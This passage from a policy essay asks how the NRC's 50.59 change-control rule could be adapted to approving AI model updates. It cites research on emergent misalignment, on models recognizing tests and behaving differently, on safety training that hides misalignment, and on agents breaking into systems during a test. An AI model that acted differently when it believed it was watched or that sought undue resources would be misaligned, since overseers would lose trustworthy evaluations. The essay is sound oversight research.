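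### Proposals that borrow from nuclear regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that developers of the highest-risk models might need a government license to release them widely, and possibly to develop them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the NRC as one of three models for a system in which developers would have to make a safety case before development began. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but warns against rules that companies can satisfy by superficially following set procedures. A list of criteria invites that kind of compliance, as at San Onofre, where Edison answered seven of the eight criteria with "N/A."

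Others doubt the comparison. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, pointed out that people who made it usually relied on a hypothetical risk from artificial general intelligence. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argued that inspectors can find enrichment plants and count uranium, whereas anyone can copy a model in seconds and run it unobserved. His objection is mainly to worldwide control of AI development, and he accepts that a government can oversee the companies within its own borders.

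In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argued that inspectors cannot audit an AI system against regulations the way they audit older technologies, because its behavior emerges from training rather than from a design. They would still regulate AI through an expert agency, adapting the model used in aviation and nuclear power.

The campaign group ControlAI has made the proposal closest to 50.59, a licensing system that would automatically approve a model if it is substantially similar to one already licensed and has no significant capability upgrades. The developer would still have to submit every model, while a nuclear licensee decides for itself whether a change needs approval and reports afterward. ControlAI's test also concerns capability, so it could pass an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users, which made the model behave worse without making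 it more capable.

Hatz's review does not mention 50.59. Nobody appears to have proposed the rule as a model for AI updates, and no regulator or developer has tried using it as one.

### Which parts already exist

| Part of the nuclear system | Closest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FSAR | System cards, and model reports under the EU's Code of Practice | A regulator's acceptance of the safety case |
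| Technical specifications | Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks | Limits that the developer cannot change by itself |
| Eight criteria | "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code, "substantially modified" in state laws | Numerical limits, and in the US any official definition |
| License amendment | None | A regulator with the power to refuse an update |
| Written evaluations | Model reports sent to the EU's AI Office | Records of updates that the developer judged too small to assess |
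| NRC inspectors | Evaluators invited by OpenAI, and Illinois auditors from 2028 | Government staff with a permanent presence |
| Sanctions | EU and state fines | State fines large enough to matter |

A nuclear licensee cannot change its plant's technical specifications without NRC approval. AI developers have no equivalent limits, because they write their own thresholds and can change them. Under a rule with criteria but no fixed limits, a developer could relax a threshold and then conclude that its update stayed below it.

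The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the guide that most licensees follow, and AI companies have a similar group, the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* describes how industry groups helped improve safety in aviation and nuclear power, and considers whether the Forum could do the same for AI. Such a group could draft the detailed guidance, and a regulator could endorse it after fixing any parts that are too lenient, as the NRC did with the institute's guide.

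AI is easier to regulate than a power plant in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the old version and test it beside the new one. A licensee that has modified its plant can't run the old version for comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favors prior approval for frontier models, warns that a company might deploy a different model from the one regulators approved. An inspector with access to the company's servers could detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the approved and deployed files.

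### A draft set of criteria

Most of the ideas behind the eight nuclear criteria apply to AI model updates, though the wording would have to change. The NRC's rule for fuel facilities is a useful second source because it explicitly covers changes to computer programs. Under that rule, a licensee needs the NRC's approval before using technologies or control systems it has no experience with, or removing certain safety features without an equivalent replacement.

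An AI version might require approval for any update that, compared with the last version the regulator assessed, does one of the following:

1. Raises the rate of harmful or unauthorized behavior by more than a tenth in any tested category.
2. Raises the score on a test of dangerous capability by more than a tenth of the gap between the old score and the threshold for stronger safeguards.
3. Gives the model a tool, permission or operating setting that the last assessment did not cover.
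4. Removes a safeguard without an equivalent replacement.
5. Relies on a training method with which the developer has no experience.
6. Changes the tests or the scoring in a way that makes problems harder to find.

The draft rule compares each update with the last assessed version, not the latest one, so small increases cannot accumulate as they can under 50.59. It covers instructions and tools as well as weights, since xAI's two failures with Grok came from changed instructions. Like 50.59, it should apply to experiments too, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

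Suppose a developer wants its model to answer health questions better and trains it further on several thousand answers written by doctors. To save money, it also plans to switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning for short questions. The last assessment covered the model with reasoning on and off. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The update adds no tools and removes no safeguards. The developer has fine-tuned models many times before and uses the same tests as last time. On a test of help with biological weapons, the old version scored 40 and the threshold is 60, so the score is allowed to rise by up to 2 points. The new version scores 41, or at most 41.6 with the margin of error.

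With reasoning on, the old version behaved harmfully in 1.00 percent of 200,000 trials and the new one in 1.04 percent of another 200,000. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the true increase is below 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the old rate. With reasoning off, the rate rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percent, far more than a tenth, so the update needs approval. The developer could apply and wait, or it could remove the option to turn reasoning off and release the update at once, at a higher running cost. Similarly, a nuclear licensee may redesign a modification to avoid needing a license amendment.

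### How many trials it takes

The example used 200,000 trials per version because small differences between small percentages are hard to detect. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. A developer wants an 80 percent chance of noticing, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of independent trials it needs for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

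Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The result is 7.84 × 0.02078 / 0.000001, or about 163,000. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same rule in another form. The smallest change a test can reliably detect is 2.8 times its standard error, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

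| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 16.5 million |

Running 163,000 trials per version is affordable if the answers are short and a computer can grade them. At an assumed one cent per answer, testing both versions would cost $3,260. If each trial were a long task for an AI agent at $5, the cost would be about $1.6 million. Trials with people, such as testing whether a model helps amateurs carry out a laboratory procedure, are not feasible at this scale because researchers have to recruit the participants. With 100 people per version, researchers could reliably detect a rise from a 10 percent success rate only if the new rate were about 25 percent or higher.

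The trials must also be independent. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and counted each set of six as one trial, since a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on the others. He cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small, which makes chance differences look real.

Since 1999 a nuclear licensee has needed approval only if it has some reason to conclude that the likelihood of a failure has risen. For AI, the same wording would reward developers who test less. With 1,000 trials per version, a developer would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent more than half the time, and could then report that it had found no increase. A regulator would do better to require the developer to show that any increase is below the limit, so that a small test counts against the update. Hatz reports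 that Wasil and colleagues recommend this approach for AI under the name "affirmative safety" and trace it to modern nuclear regulation. If the update has changed nothing, about 122,000 trials per version give the developer an 80 percent chance of showing that the failure rate has risen by less than a tenth.

Testing many categories adds to the cost. A harmless update that has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of 20 independent categories has only about a 1 percent chance of passing in all of them. To raise that to 80 percent, the developer would need roughly 306,000 trials per version in each category, or about 12 million answers. At one cent each, that is about $122,000, which a large company could pay for an important update but not for every edit to a model's instructions. For small edits, the developer could look only for a doubling, which takes about 92,000 answers across the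 20 categories and costs less than $1,000. If the developer missed a harmful edit, the check on the next edit could still catch it, because the developer compares each version with the same assessed one.

### No approved baseline

A licensee compares its plant with an FSAR that the NRC reviewed before issuing the license. No regulator has accepted the risks of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 in the same way, so a developer that shows its update is no worse than the last version is comparing it with a model no regulator has approved. A system card also records less than an FSAR. An FSAR explains why the emergency pumps will refill the reactor, while a system card mostly reports which problems testers looked for and how many they found.

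The best reply is that a comparison can be useful even if the baseline is imperfect. Many older plants had FSARs with little detail, and 50.59 still gave their licensees and inspectors something definite to check. The EU's Code already lets a developer compare a new model with one it has fully assessed. A regulator could likewise start with the developer's own assessment as a provisional baseline and review it later.

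This reply is good enough for a rule meant to stop models from getting worse, but not for one meant to establish that they are safe, because someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The NRC made that decision when it licensed each plant, so applying 50.59 doesn't require making it.

### Small changes with wide effects

Nuclear engineers can screen most changes by reasoning about what they could affect. New bearings may affect a pump, and through it cooling, but they won't affect the fire alarms. AI developers can't rule out side effects of fine-tuning this way. Betley and colleagues, whose experiment Kaplan summarizes, trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, it asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little such effect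 when the code was presented as having an educational purpose.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, but its size varied widely. Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code, and they gave misaligned answers 0.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent before the training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.0 to 40.7 percent. The effect depends on the topic of the training data as well as the model. Insecure code had little effect on models in the Qwen 2.5 family, but Nghiem and colleagues found that bad medical advice misaligned one of them.

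Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the model about other subjects, such as whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. The table shows how far its rate of acceptable answers fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice, and how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

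| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in acceptable answers about self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| The same, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

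A developer that tested the 75 percent version only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. If an operator had later switched reasoning off to save money, the model would have given harmful medical advice 42 percent of the time. In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that an overall score across seven categories of behavior did not change even though the scores for some categories did. The draft criteria therefore apply to each category and each operating setting separately.

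Kaplan used two small models and caused the harm deliberately, so his figures do not measure how often ordinary updates go wrong. Training on correct advice barely changed the model's answers about self-interest. But Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data can erode a model's safety training. Commercial models also change while in use. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had not changed.

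A developer therefore should not screen out an update because its description sounds harmless. It can run a broad set of automated tests on every update, including those it expects to be trivial. A nuclear licensee has no equivalent, because it can't rerun every accident each time it replaces a valve. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict its scores on particular questions afterward. If that works for large commercial models, developers could focus their tests on the areas where problems are most likely, though they would still miss harm in any category they don't test.

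### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a pump, a language model may behave differently if it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can make test results misleading in either direction. A model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it recognizes a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

Models do seem able to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could pick the test prompt from a pair, one of each kind, more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models wrote that they might be in a test, but very rarely. They probably recognize tests more often than that, because a model can notice without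 writing it down. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more likely to misbehave after researchers suppressed such remarks.

It is less clear how much a model's ability to recognize tests distorts a comparison between two versions. Kaplan found as much change with his most test-like questions as with the others, and he cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Much of the distortion cancels out if both versions recognize tests equally often and react in the same way, but not if the update makes the model better at recognizing tests or more inclined to change its behavior when it does. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

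Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, with personal details removed, and by watching how a new version behaves with a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. They can also measure directly how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and treat a clear increase as a reason to require approval. None of these measures would reliably expose a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity worth misbehaving for, and nuclear regulation has no technique that would.

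### Frequent updates and few experts

No regulator could review every edit to a model's instructions, and 50.59 exists to deal with the same problem at nuclear plants. Licensees screen about nine changes a week at the average reactor and fully evaluate very few of them. An AI developer using automated tests as the screen could handle a similar number of changes in hours.

Urgent fixes need separate treatment. If users discover a way around a safeguard, the developer should be able to block it immediately and finish the tests within a few days.

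The lack of experts is harder to solve. The NRC's limit for reviewing most license amendments is 12 months, and an AI model version would often be replaced before a review that long ended. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks while competing for staff with the companies it regulates. Some of the papers in Hatz's review propose having private auditors check a developer's management and security under public supervision, while government specialists concentrate on the evaluations most important for safety. That would help as long as the government kept enough specialists to recognize a poor audit.

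### The incentive to answer "no"

A developer has an incentive to decide that an update needs no approval, because it can then release the update immediately. Nuclear licensees have the same incentive, but it is probably stronger for AI companies because a competitor may release a better model the following week. The penalties in US state law do little to offset this incentive. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $192 million a week. If a week's delay cost it 1 percent of that, it would lose $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum fine for a violation in California.

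Numerical criteria leave less room for convenient judgments than words such as "significant", but a developer can still influence the numbers, for example by training the model on the test questions or similar ones. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. An outside body should therefore keep some tests secret, vary their form and run them itself on a random selection of updates, including ones the developer screened out.

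The regulator could also encourage honesty by making applications quick and their outcomes fairly predictable. If an application took two weeks, a developer would gain little by arguing that it did not need one. Koonin also warns that a company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use. A country can still regulate what companies sell to its residents, but no rule about updates can control how people change a model whose weights are already public.

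### Three possible designs

A government could adopt the whole 50.59 arrangement, with written criteria and prior approval for updates that meet any of them. It could instead approve a developer's process for testing updates and let the developer release whatever passes. The FDA's change control plans and the NRC's proposed programs for methods of evaluation are versions of this. The lightest option is to require developers to record and disclose their decisions, and to have auditors check them afterward.

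| Design | What must exist first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria with prior approval | A law that lets a regulator refuse updates, an assessed baseline for each model, agreed tests and limits, and reviewers who can answer within weeks | Slow, and demands the most expertise |
| Approval of the developer's process | A standard for good testing, evidence that the tests predict behavior in use, and inspectors who check that the developer follows the process | Misses any kind of failure that the process does not test for |
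| Disclosure with audit | A duty to record every decision not to re-test, and qualified auditors with access to models and staff | Finds mistakes after release |

Of the three, only prior approval could stop a dangerous update that its developer reported honestly but still wanted to release. It is also the furthest from US policy. According to Koonin, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary program for testing frontier models and ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The essay *What Should Be Done* argues that the order has created a licensing system in practice. It reports that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. If that is right, the government can already hold back a model, but developers have no published criteria for predicting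 when it will.

Approving a process suits frequent updates better, since the regulator reviews the process once and the developer can then release many versions. It also fits the blogger Reddy's argument that AI rules should apply to companies, not to particular products. The FDA can approve such a plan because a program that reads lung scans has one purpose and a measurable accuracy. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, so the plan would need tests for far more kinds of failure. There is also still only weak evidence that a model's test results predict its behavior in use. A regulator could start with a narrower class of updates, such as retrained safeguards, for which the developer can measure success fairly directly.

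Disclosure with audit needs the least preparation. Koonin recommends something close to it instead of approval before release. Developers would have to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence. He warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater." If Illinois made developers record why they judged an update too small to report, its auditors could check those reasons. After a few years, a regulator could also learn from the records how often updates make models worse, which it would need to know before setting any numerical limit.
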